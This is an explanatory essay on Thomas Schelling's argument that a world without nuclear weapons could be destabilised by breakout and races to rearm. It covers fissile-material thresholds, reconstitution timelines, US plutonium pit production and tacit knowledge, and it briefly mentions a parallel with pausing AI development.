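# Breakout and rearmament as an argument against a world without nuclear weapons, and its parallel in the debate on pausing AI

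## What zero, breakout and reconstitution mean

The breakout argument against abolishing nuclear weapons is that states which gave up their weapons would still be able to rebuild them, so a serious crisis between them could become a race to rearm, with the winner tempted to strike first. The American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling gave the argument its best-known form. Critics of a pause in AI development similarly argue that computing power and better methods would accumulate during the pause, ready for whoever resumed first.

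Abolition has long been an official goal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may have nuclear weapons and nearly all others promise not to acquire them. The treaty also commits its members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. Serious discussion of complete abolition lapsed in the 1960s and revived only in January 2007, when four veterans of American security policy, Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz, called for it in *The Wall Street Journal*. President Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009. That autumn, Schelling (2009) complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that none of the proposals he had seen explained why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

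The goal is remote at present. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, about 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes these estimates, puts Russia's total at 5,420, the United States' at 5,042 and China's at 620. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, leaving those forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits, and that a summit with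 the Russian and Chinese presidents on November 19 produced only a promise of dialogue. Seventy-five states, none of them nuclear-armed, have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that their first review conference closed on December 4 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence.

### What a weapon requires

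A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a working design, people with the skill to build the weapon, and a way to deliver it to a target. Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, it is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel.

For an industrial country, fissile material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain. The basic design knowledge is eighty years old and would remain after warheads were destroyed. A country with a nuclear power industry already employs many of the right kinds of engineer, and one with an air force has aircraft that it might adapt. But natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and plutonium barely occurs in nature. A state must therefore either enrich uranium or irradiate it in a reactor and then chemically extract plutonium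 from the intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes need large, specialized plants that take years to build and are difficult, though not impossible, to hide. Once a state has the material, the remaining work is shorter and harder for outsiders to see, so inspectors concentrate on the material. Kristensen and Korda also estimate secret arsenals partly from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has probably produced.

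Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, use a threshold called the significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), quoted in the explainer *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. The threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

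A significant quantity is an amount used to set goals for inspection. It includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The uranium figure is for uranium-235 alone, so 25 kilograms means about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. The amounts are still small. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fill less than half a liter, and Schelling remarked that he could hide enough for a bomb in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

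How far a disarmed state would have to go to rebuild its weapons would thus depend heavily on what it had done with its material and plants. A state that had taken its warheads apart and put the plutonium in a guarded store would restart near the end of the process, while one that had also disposed of the plutonium and torn down the plants would restart much nearer the beginning.

### Having the bomb as a schedule

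In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, Schelling published an article asking whether India "had the bomb". He argued that people who asked this wanted to know whether India had the expertise, personnel, laboratories and equipment to produce a weapon if it decided to, and did not much care whether it already had a finished one in storage. In 2009 he repeated his earlier comparison with Switzerland, saying that it did not really have an army but could have one the next day if it decided to.

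It is therefore useful to describe a state's nuclear capability as a schedule of how many weapons, and of what yield, its government could mobilize by what time. Let N(t) be the number of usable weapons a state would have t days after deciding to build them. Abolition sets N(0) to zero for every state, but does not by itself change N(30) or N(1,000), which depend on the people, materials, plants and delivery vehicles that make up the state's mobilization base.

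The time needed to build or rebuild nuclear weapons can vary widely. By Schelling's count, the United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, which it had to invent along the way. He guessed that India might need a few weeks or less to rebuild, depending on how ready it kept its personnel and supplies. He thought no treaty could eliminate mobilization bases entirely, since the first one had started from nothing in 1940.

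James Woolsey reasoned the same way in 1993, when, as director of the CIA, he told an audience that for India and Pakistan there was very little difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010), a study by a former American nonproliferation official, reports the remark but cautions that most countries with the potential to build weapons could not do so nearly that fast. The same caution applies to the Swiss comparison, because Switzerland trains its reservists to turn out at short notice, whereas in a weapons complex that nobody maintains, the staff retire and the equipment deteriorates. Two states may therefore both "have the bomb" in Schelling's sense even though one would need years longer than the other to build a weapon.

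### Breakout, reconstitution and latency

Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain the forbidden capability before others can respond. An open breakout might begin with a formal notice of withdrawal, which the NPT permits with three months' warning, or with a country expelling inspectors and seizing a plant. American planners foresaw such seizures as early as 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the first serious US plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed putting dangerous plants under an international authority but conceded, as Ford relates, that the authority could not defend them by force against their host countries. After an open breakout, everyone knows it has begun, and the outcome depends on how quickly each side can build.

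In a secret breakout, the violator starts before the others know about it. A government might declare most of its warheads or plutonium and hide the rest, or it might join the agreement honestly and build a concealed plant twenty years later. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, whose views Ford summarizes, presumed that states would hide some weapons or components as a hedge against others doing the same. The key measure is the response window, the time a party has to act on a discovered violation before the violator's gain becomes decisive. The window may be long if inspectors find a half-built enrichment plant, but there may be no window at all if they learn of ten hidden warheads only when the owner announces them.

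Reconstitution means rebuilding nuclear weapons after giving them up. Ford also uses the word for a nuclear power that enlarges an arsenal it had been shrinking, but the breakout argument concerns the return of weapons to a world that has none. If one state breaks out, its rival may reconstitute in self-defense, and the physical work is the same in both cases. A government that sees its neighbor reopen a plutonium plant may therefore be unable to tell whether the neighbor is planning aggression or reacting in fear to a rumor that the government itself is rearming.

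The order in which states begin, and the speed at which they build, fix the length of the monopoly window, during which the first to rearm has usable weapons and its rival has none. Suppose that state A needs T_A days to finish its first weapon, that state B needs T_B, and that B starts d days after A. The window is then

d + T_B − T_A

days long, provided that the sum is positive. If both need 90 days and B starts 20 days late, A has a monopoly for 20 days. If B is also slower and needs 150 days, the window grows to 80. A late starter that is fast enough can close it completely. The formula assumes that A does not interfere with B's work in the meantime, which is of course the very thing Schelling doubted.

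A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not. Many states have acquired this capacity with no military purpose, and Ford distinguishes latency that a government maintains as deliberate policy from latency that is a by-product of civilian nuclear technology. According to work from 1997 that he cites, perhaps 40 states were technically capable of building nuclear weapons, and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Latency can have diplomatic effects even if nobody ever uses it to build a weapon. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the American secretary of state flew to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and the Japanese foreign minister then declared that Japan had no need of nuclear weapons. Ford interprets this as an ally gaining security in the present from weapons it might build in the future, though the visit alone is not enough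 to establish how much of the reassurance was due to Japan's latency.

A state has a virtual arsenal if it deliberately keeps the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons in order to deter others from breakout. Writers use the term inconsistently. The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whose 1997 volume did much to spread it, had in mind partly dismantled weapons, with warheads removed from their missiles, that a state could reassemble within days or weeks. These are much closer to usable bombs than a factory and a set of drawings are.

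### Two kinds of stability

Strategists also use "stability" for two properties, and either can exist without the other. Arms-race stability exists when states have little reason to add to their forces in peacetime. Crisis stability exists when no side in a crisis gains by acting first. Two rivals with missiles on submarines may spend decades building up their forces and still have no reason to shoot in a crisis, because neither can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Two disarmed rivals might have complete arms-race stability, building nothing for forty years, yet each have a strong reason to act first as soon as a confrontation begins.

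At zero, a peacetime arms race would be a competition over how quickly states could rearm. Ford reports that Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who favored deterrence with actual nuclear weapons but thought poorly of "virtual" deterrence, which relies on the ability to build them, expected states to worry constantly about falling behind in the capacity for rapid production. In a crisis, "acting first" could mean starting to rearm before the rival does, or using the first finished weapons while the rival still has none. If their plants were too well protected or too widely scattered for a handful of bombs to destroy, states might race to rebuild but still see little to gain from attacking.

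Schelling recalled that Cold War thinking about crisis stability contained two conflicting ideas. One was that urgent preparations should be unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy. The other was that they should be so visible that the enemy could see when they were not taking place. An inspection regime at zero would strongly favor visibility. This would help a state that is not rearming to prove it, but a state that does begin to rearm, even defensively, may prompt all the others to do the same.

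### Which zero the argument is about

People who call for zero do not all want the same thing. Ford lists six possible meanings:

1. A handful of countries keep a few weapons, which defenses and the rebuilding capacity of others have made more or less useless except as the core of a larger force.
2. Weapons exist, but no state deploys them.
3. No state owns nuclear weapons, though an international body might hold some or control the technology.
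4. No weapons exist, but states keep some capacity to produce them indefinitely.
5. No weapons exist, and international efforts monitor or suppress the technology so that nobody ever rebuilds.
6. No weapons exist, and nobody wants them any longer.

The breakout argument applies only to a strict zero, a world in which no state or international body holds an assembled nuclear weapon. If a few weapons remain, the question is instead whether small arsenals are stable. Critics of leaving weapons undeployed similarly fear a rush to put warheads back on missiles, but in that case the weapons already exist. If an international body owned the weapons, the quickest route to breakout would be to seize them.

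Within the strict zero, the argument applies whether states keep their capacity to rebuild or try to suppress it. Ford reads Schelling as addressing any world in which people still know how to build nuclear weapons. This seems right, because Schelling's case rests on mobilization bases that no treaty could entirely remove. Suppression would lower N(t) and delay the first weapon, but it would not keep N(t) at zero forever. The argument does not apply only if nobody wants the weapons, and anyone who assumes this needs to explain why states would not want them again once the first major war began.

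The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 75 states have joined, comes closest to the version of zero in which states suppress the capacity to build weapons. It requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its weapons facilities or convert them irreversibly. But it allows members to run civilian reactors, which give them some latent capacity to build weapons.

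## Schelling's argument that a disarmed world would be less stable

Around 1960, American strategists began to ask how this leftover capacity would affect the chances of war. Kahn gave one of the bleaker answers in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Ford quotes. If a disarmament agreement broke down, one side might take a large lead in rearming because it had cheated beforehand or was better at it. Its leaders might feel obliged to perform a "great public service" by stopping the arms race before a new balance of terror could form, and the surest way to stop it would be to get rid of the opponent.

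The tone is sardonic, but Kahn meant the reasoning seriously. The leading side might attack even if it doesn't want conquest, because it expects to lose its advantage and then live under the threat of annihilation, which an attack now could prevent. The trailing side can foresee this, so it has a reason to rearm quickly or to have hidden weapons in advance. Kahn thought a fully disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable" unless someone found a reliable way to deal with hidden weapons.

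Kahn still held this view two decades later. *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (Kahn, 1984) argued that policy should aim for a safer world, which fewer weapons might or might not bring. Almost 50,000 nuclear weapons existed at the time. Kahn expected some to survive any ban, and even if none did, the weapons-grade material and the knowledge of how to use it would remain. Anyone who had hidden weapons or material would have an "extraordinary advantage" over everyone else.

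### Schelling in the 1960s

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of an essay from the fall of 1960, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union reduce the danger of surprise attack by cooperating to make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that neither would gain by striking first. He called this "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world, but he doubted that disarmament would bring peace. Arms races could still follow, and they might be more violent if they started from a low level, because a small illicit advantage counts for more when the other side has almost nothing. He also suspected some abolitionists of a double standard, since modern institutions capable of abolishing arms and preventing arms races forever might also be capable of keeping the peace without abolishing arms.

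Schelling's evidence that large arsenals had a steadying effect was thin. He pointed to what he saw as American complacency after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, which he could explain only by the number of weapons the United States already had. Yet in *Arms and Influence* (1966), he recalled that Sputnik had helped set off a spurt in the American missile program.

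He revised parts of his *Foreign Affairs* articles for that book. He had published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" in the journal in 1962, and a section of the book on stability in a disarmed world takes up the same subject. Schelling wrote that, short of "universal brain surgery", people would remember how to build the weapons, so disarmament could slow a war down but not make it impossible. His example was the United States in September 1939, which was close to totally disarmed by the standards of 1944. Virtually none of the munitions that American forces later used existed yet. This delayed American participation in the war but did not prevent it.

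Weapons are normally the most urgent targets in a war. He argued that disarmed enemies would instead target standby plants, stored components, trained staff and any vehicle that could carry a bomb. Each side would try to preserve its own mobilization base and destroy the other's, and nuclear facilities would be like the king in chess. High explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to begin with. The attacker would need only to win the rearmament race, not to defeat the enemy's defenses, and if its lead looked decisive it might send an ultimatum instead of fighting.

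In 1966 Schelling held that a disarmed world could be more or less stable than an armed one, depending on whether the remaining military potential gave an advantage to speed and surprise or made it safe to wait. He did not conclude that disarmament was a mistake, but wanted negotiators to design for "stable equal readiness for rearmament". States would duplicate and disperse their standby plants and reserve staff so that a few bombs could not stop them from rearming. Retaliatory forces should be easier to rebuild than forces suited to surprise attack. If rearming took longer, a small head start would be less valuable and states would have more time to renegotiate, although he warned that a longer race does not necessarily weaken the wish to win it.

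The disarmament proposed in the 1960s was also broader than the version discussed now. Under general and complete disarmament, states would have given up most of their conventional forces as well as their nuclear weapons, and Schelling imagined commercial pilots flying with emergency mobilization orders in their briefcases. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would leave bombers and missiles in service. A state that had rebuilt a warhead would already have a way to deliver it, and it could attack a rival's plutonium plant with conventional missiles on the first day of a war. Such a ban might therefore leave states less time to respond to rearmament than the disarmament Schelling first analyzed, but it would also leave them with armed forces to use against a violator.

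### The argument in six premises

By 2009 Schelling was much less even-handed. An endnote to his essay of that year named two exceptions to the general acceptance of abolition as a goal. One was "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy", by Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA. *The Wall Street Journal* published it in November 2007, ten months after publishing the appeal by Kissinger and the others. The second exception was a 2008 paper by the political scientist Charles Glaser on the instability of small nuclear arsenals.

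The 2009 essay is mostly questions and scenarios, and Schelling did not number his steps. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. No agreement can abolish the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons.
2. Inspectors cannot rule out hidden fissile material, and responsible governments will assume that others have kept some.
3. A major war, or the approach of one, makes rebuilding urgent.
4. The first state to rebuild can coerce its rivals or destroy their means of rebuilding.
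5. Each capable state therefore prepares in advance to race and to pre-empt.
6. Deterrence among existing arsenals is calm by comparison.

If all six are true, then a world without nuclear weapons is less safe than one in which some states keep small, secure arsenals.

Schelling's second premise applies to responsible governments, not just malicious ones. He believed that a responsible government would make sure it had fissile material available for a crisis, and that it must at least assume other responsible governments would do the same. He thought the material would be easy to hide, for example at the bottom of a well, where the water would keep radiation detectors from finding plutonium. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could put success in doubt, but he did not estimate how many people would have to know the secret, or for how long.

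Schelling again relied on the 1940s for his premise about war. The United States entered World War II without nuclear weapons and used them before it ended. He asked whether a government that knew how to make nuclear weapons would accept defeat in a conventional war without resorting to them.

### What might follow a race to rearm

Schelling described several ways a race to rearm could end. The first state to obtain weapons might use them against its enemies' mobilization bases, keep building more, and use the growing stockpile to demand surrender. It might instead only threaten to use them unless its enemies stopped rearming and let in "inspectors" or "saboteurs" to find their people, laboratories and hidden material. Or it might attack the enemy's leadership while demanding surrender. He said he could think of worse outcomes, and that everyone involved would be acting in self-defense.

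The demand for inspectors had a rough precedent in the war against Germany. Some people in the American nuclear weapons program had feared that the Germans would get the bomb. If Germany had still been fighting when the American bombs were ready, Schelling noted, the United States might have considered dropping one on Berlin and demanding that Germany admit teams to find and destroy its nuclear establishment. People speculated about this long afterward.

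Schelling also described a more hopeful ending, in which the rivals "might, just might" negotiate a crash "rearmament agreement". All sides would build minimum deterrent arsenals, and inspectors would use the procedures already in place for disarmament to check that nobody built faster than agreed. Each government would get what it most needed from the race, protection against being the only one unarmed, and none would have a monopoly.

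This would be very hard to arrange in the first days of a war. The rivals would have to keep admitting each other's inspectors, agree on numbers, and match their pace even if one could build much faster than the other. Schelling considered a similar difficulty in his 1960 essay. He imagined a crisis so severe that both superpowers would suddenly want "preventive arms control" instead of a pre-emptive war, and he thought that success might depend on having procedures, staff and equipment ready in advance. By the same reasoning, states should draft a rearmament agreement while they are all still disarmed. An abolition treaty with such an annex would be odd, but states that expected the annex to be followed would have less reason to strike first. If they ever used it, they would end up with the small arsenals that Schelling preferred.

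The kind of rearmament would also matter. Schelling pointed out in 1966 that an American president might cite a loss of confidence in the agreement and publicly propose a well-protected force plainly designed for retaliation. That would give other states much less cause for alarm than a wartime crash program of bombs, trained crews and long-range aircraft.

### Which premises carry the most weight

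The most certain premise of Schelling's argument is that states could rebuild nuclear weapons, but this alone doesn't show that a disarmed world would be less stable. If every state needed ten years to rebuild, most wars would end before anyone had a weapon, and other governments would have ample time to react. The argument works only if states could rebuild fast enough to matter during a crisis or war.

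Hidden material makes the danger worse, but two governments that had honestly given up every gram could still race to rearm, only more slowly. Hidden stocks shorten the race and prevent each side from knowing where the other is starting from. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is three weeks or three years from a weapon may feel that it has to plan for three weeks, even if the stock it suspects does not exist.

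Schelling argued that major war would be possible in a world without nuclear weapons because it had always happened in such a world before. Abolitionists can reply that the great powers would disarm only after their relations had improved so much that war between them was remote. Schelling had partly answered this in 1966. He did not expect a disarmament agreement to reduce tensions automatically, and he thought no sober person could be confident that war was over without at least some decades of experience. The abolitionists' reply still has some force, since a world able to agree to eliminate nuclear weapons would already differ from the world of 1939. But relations could worsen again after disarmament, and countries would still be able to rebuild the weapons.

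Most of Schelling's argument depends on the claim that the first state to rebuild nuclear weapons could coerce or disarm the others. That requires its monopoly to last long enough to be used. Either that state must know where its rival's plants and stocks are and have enough deliverable weapons to destroy them, or the rival must give in to threats. Protected or scattered plants would therefore undercut the claim, and with it much of the reason for every state to prepare to pre-empt.

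It is unclear how many weapons would be enough. In 1966, Schelling wrote that the side expecting to be first to "a few dozen megatons" would expect to dominate, and that it would use its first few weapons to spoil the enemy's rearmament. Two dozen megatons is the combined yield of 1,200 simple 20-kiloton bombs, each roughly the size of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. A state could reach that total quickly only if it had stocks of suitable material and could rebuild hydrogen bombs, as the former nuclear powers presumably could. In 2009 he suggested a far lower number, writing that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". A few bombs may be enough against a country with one plutonium plant in a known place, but the higher figure seems closer to what an attacker would want against a country with a dozen dispersed workshops.

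Schelling wrote in his 2009 essay that the urge to pre-empt "would dominate" in a disarmed world, but he gave little argument for this. Early in his career, he had treated the advantage of going first as something that good design might reduce. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, replied to the essay that it was far from self-evident that the temptation to pre-empt would be irresistible.

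Schelling also suggested that former nuclear powers might announce that they could rebuild quickly and would promptly match any rearmament they detected, which would be a kind of mutual deterrence without weapons. He added that a state might respond by rushing to finish a bomb to use on the other side's facilities. The same plants and staff could therefore support either deterrence or a race. The outcome depends on how much a state loses by moving second, which Schelling does not try to estimate in the essay.

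Schelling expected the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries to keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons and lists of foreign nuclear plants to attack, and to rehearse both. Their intelligence agencies would give the highest priority to locating enemy mobilization bases and judging how ready they were. Fear could produce these preparations even if the advantage of going first were small, because a government that learned its plants were on such a list would have good reason to draw up its own.

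### A comparison with small arsenals

Schelling's conclusion compares a disarmed world with an armed one, so someone can accept that a disarmed world would be tense and still prefer it if the armed world is worse. He objected to eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, but he wrote that drastic reductions made sense and might not require extensive analysis. He thought the prospects for large American and Russian cuts were good, and he allowed that zero might be useful as an abstract goal to motivate them.

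Schelling also cared more about how vulnerable the remaining weapons were than about how many there were. Some reformers wanted to store warheads away from their missiles. Schelling objected that an enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together, and that warheads stored in clusters would make better targets. Kahn had similarly warned that if the superpowers cut their arsenals to very small and probably vulnerable forces, implausible scenarios for nuclear war could become plausible. The case against eliminating nuclear weapons is therefore strongest when the alternative is a modest force that can survive an attack, such as one carried on submarines.

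A world can also be less safe because war is more likely or because war would be more destructive. In his 1966 book, Schelling described a difficult choice between reducing one risk and reducing the other, and he thought that a war between disarmed powers might do less damage than one fought with existing forces. The attacker, facing no retaliation, could proceed slowly enough to negotiate before it had destroyed its victim. Suppose that a nuclear war between rearming states would involve 10 weapons and one between states with small arsenals would involve 200. Disarmament would then increase the expected number of weapons used only if it made nuclear war more than 20 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and rearming states might build and use hundreds more weapons after the first 10. But the example shows why an argument about stability alone cannot settle which world is safer.

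Schelling probably judged disarmament more harshly in 2009 partly because he had come to think better of the alternative, a world with nuclear weapons. In 1960, he had written that existing military policies could not promise security from a major thermonuclear war. By 2009, the world had gone more than 63 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, through about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons. Schelling credited mutual deterrence and a "taboo" against nuclear use, and recalled that the United States had taken a couple of decades to get the vulnerability of its forces under control. He saw no new arms race coming among the nuclear powers, and did not want to trade this "nuclear quiet" for a world in which a brief race to rearm could preoccupy every former nuclear state. In a 2008 preface to the reissued *Arms and Influence*, he had written that nobody he knew of worried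 about a nuclear confrontation between the United States and the new Russia.

That premise has weakened the most since 2009. A publication of the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, describes rapidly increasing nuclear tensions and cites the US government's expectation of facing two major nuclear rivals by the 2030s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces has since expired. Existing deterrence now looks less calm than it did in 2009, though the same hostility would also make a race to rearm more likely in a disarmed world.

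## How quickly a disarmed state could rebuild

Hardly anyone disputes Schelling's first premise, that no agreement can abolish the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons. People disagree much more about how long rebuilding would take.

Rebuilding has roughly six stages. The government must decide to rebuild and choose what to build. It must obtain fissile material. Its factories must make the components, including the plutonium core, which Americans call a pit, and the explosives, electronics and other non-nuclear parts. Workers must then assemble the weapon, and scientists must certify that it will work, probably without a test explosion. The armed forces also need an aircraft or missile that can carry it.

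Some of this work can overlap. Suppose that a government needs D days to decide, M to obtain material, F to shape the material into parts, P to make all the other parts, and A to assemble the weapon and fit it to a carrier. Its first weapon then takes about

D + max(M + F, P) + A

days. Certification is missing because a government in a hurry could skip it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb, a design it had never tested. If M is several years, the other terms hardly matter. If M is close to zero because the material is sitting in a store, the answer depends on F and P, and those are the stages that have given the American weapons complex so much trouble since the Cold War.

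D, the time a government would take to decide to rebuild, is the hardest term to estimate. A cabinet at war might decide in an afternoon, but a democracy in peacetime might argue for years, and Schelling wondered whether a political party could campaign openly for leaving the treaty. The government would also have to decide what forces to build and what to use them for, and Ford found that essentially nobody had thought seriously about either question.

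### Why stored material matters most

Explosives and electronics are easy to destroy. But plutonium and uranium are elements, so crushing them or treating them with chemicals leaves them as useful for weapons as before. According to *Defining Disarmament*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, making this material takes far more effort than machining it into components.

The wartime American program supports this. According to the sociologist MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. The managers of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, hardly worried about the cost of their experiments because they knew the plutonium for a bomb had cost about a billion 1940s dollars. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and had weapons ready by the summer of 1945. It could work that fast partly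 because the plants were being built at the same time.

Later programs were mostly slower. The political scientist Nicholas Miller told McClatchy News (2025) that states that acquired nuclear weapons took about ten years on average. Those states were building for the first time, whereas a former nuclear power would start with proven designs and at least some records.

A store of material removes most of this delay. Iran Watch estimated that the same Iranian enrichment plant would need 16 months to produce enough uranium for five weapons from natural uranium, five months from low-enriched uranium and about two weeks from uranium enriched to 60 percent, though making a working weapon could take at least several more months. Those last months are F, P and A, which a store of enriched uranium does not shorten.

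### The slow return of pit production

In 1989, after an FBI raid, the United States closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium pits for its nuclear warheads. The plant was badly contaminated and halfway through a production run for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Some years later the government gave the job to Los Alamos, which delivered its first new pit in 2003. The pit did not pass its quality review until 2007, 18 years after the closure.

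Ford learned what had gone wrong by interviewing people at the laboratory. Los Alamos had to satisfy health and environmental rules that Rocky Flats had never met, so it needed new ways of machining, welding and inspecting plutonium. It also formed the metal by a different method, which slightly changed how the pit performed. The W88 has narrow margins, and the United States had stopped the underground tests in 1992 that would once have shown whether the change mattered. One expert told Ford that they had managed it after ten years, "but it was really hard", and asked whether anyone could do it after 20 years, or 50.

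That success did not lead to steady production. In 2011, workers mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph, and the plutonium facility at Los Alamos shut down for several years. Since 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, has planned to make 30 pits a year there and another 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina. By law, Los Alamos had to make at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When the Washington Times (2025) asked whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, the NNSA declined to answer, citing classification. In April 2026 the energy secretary told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, and he hoped for 80 pits a year by 2030 (Salem 2026, in *EnergySec*).

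Savannah River is further behind. Government auditors now expect the plant to be finished in September 2035, 46 years after Rocky Flats closed, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports that in October the NNSA set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building.

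A frightened government would probably need less than 46 years, because the United States has had little reason to hurry. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, point out that the pits in the stockpile are about 37 to 48 years old, while the JASON group of scientific advisers concluded in 2006 that most would last at least a century. The United States has also faced peacetime obstacles that a government racing to rearm would not accept, such as public hearings. *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026) describes how the agency had to hold them on five dates in May 2026, after a judge found that it had not properly studied the environmental effects of its plan.

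In other ways the American record overstates how quickly a disarmed state could rebuild. Throughout these years the United States had thousands of warheads to study, working weapons laboratories and a lot of money. A state that had been disarmed for thirty years might have none of these.

The long life of pits is also a problem for abolitionists. A state that dismantled its warheads but stored the pits could skip both M and F when it rebuilt, even generations later.

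### Fogbank and binary alloy

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, another submarine missile warhead. In 2000 the United States began planning to refurbish the W76, with work due to start in 2007, and then found that nobody could make Fogbank any more. The NNSA had kept few records of the process used in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers designed a new process, but its product was not quite equivalent to the original. They got it right in 2008, though at first they did not know why it worked. Ford relates that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity that the material needed and the new process left out. Better records might not have helped, because the original makers would not have recorded an impurity they had not noticed.

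Something similar happened with the "binary" alloy used for the cases that enclose essential parts of American warheads. For two decades the United States relied on a limited supply made years earlier. It regained the ability to produce the alloy only in November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

Both materials are used in modern thermonuclear warheads, but a bomb of the 1945 type needs neither. One American expert asked Ford, "Are you trying to rebuild an F-22 from scratch? Or just a biplane?" Some of the people Ford interviewed thought that a workforce that had never built or tested the current American designs might barely be able to reproduce them. A 1940s design would be much easier to build, but those bombs were large, inefficient and unsuited to present-day missiles. A state that wanted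 weapons quickly would probably have to build a crude bomb and deliver it by aircraft. Even if it had kept bombers for conventional war, it would need to maintain suitable equipment on them and train crews to deliver nuclear weapons.

### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". Designing and building a weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks, which would survive disarmament. People cannot fully write tacit knowledge down. They learn it by practice or from someone who already has it, much as they learn to ride a bicycle. If design work stopped and the last designers died without successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

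Part of their evidence is that the wartime physicists badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had taken for granted.

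The Soviet bomb project offers some evidence that rebuilding would be slow even with a detailed design. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. But *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, acknowledges that they also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. It is hard to say how much of the four years was due to missing skill and how much to missing plutonium.

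Designers interviewed at the two main American weapons laboratories in the years before 1995 said that computers had not removed the need for judgment. The programs they used to predict explosions left out some of the physics, and designers adjusted them against the results of real tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive power came within 25 percent of it. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States at the time. A disarmed state would have old test data but eventually nobody who had taken part in a test, and new tests would take time to arrange. An expert quoted in TWZ's *How Long It Will Take Russia To Resume Nuclear Detonation Tests* guessed that Russia would need several months, possibly more than six, to prepare a fully instrumented test, even though it has kept its test site active.

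Ford heard much the same about staff. In the late 1990s, 34 percent of scientists and engineers in the American weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20 percent nationally. Designers told him they learned their craft through something like an apprenticeship. One scientist thought that almost any equipment could be rebuilt with enough money, but that lost knowledge might be practically impossible to recover. His sources had an interest in saying this because their laboratories depend on public money, but the trouble with Fogbank suggests the problem was real.

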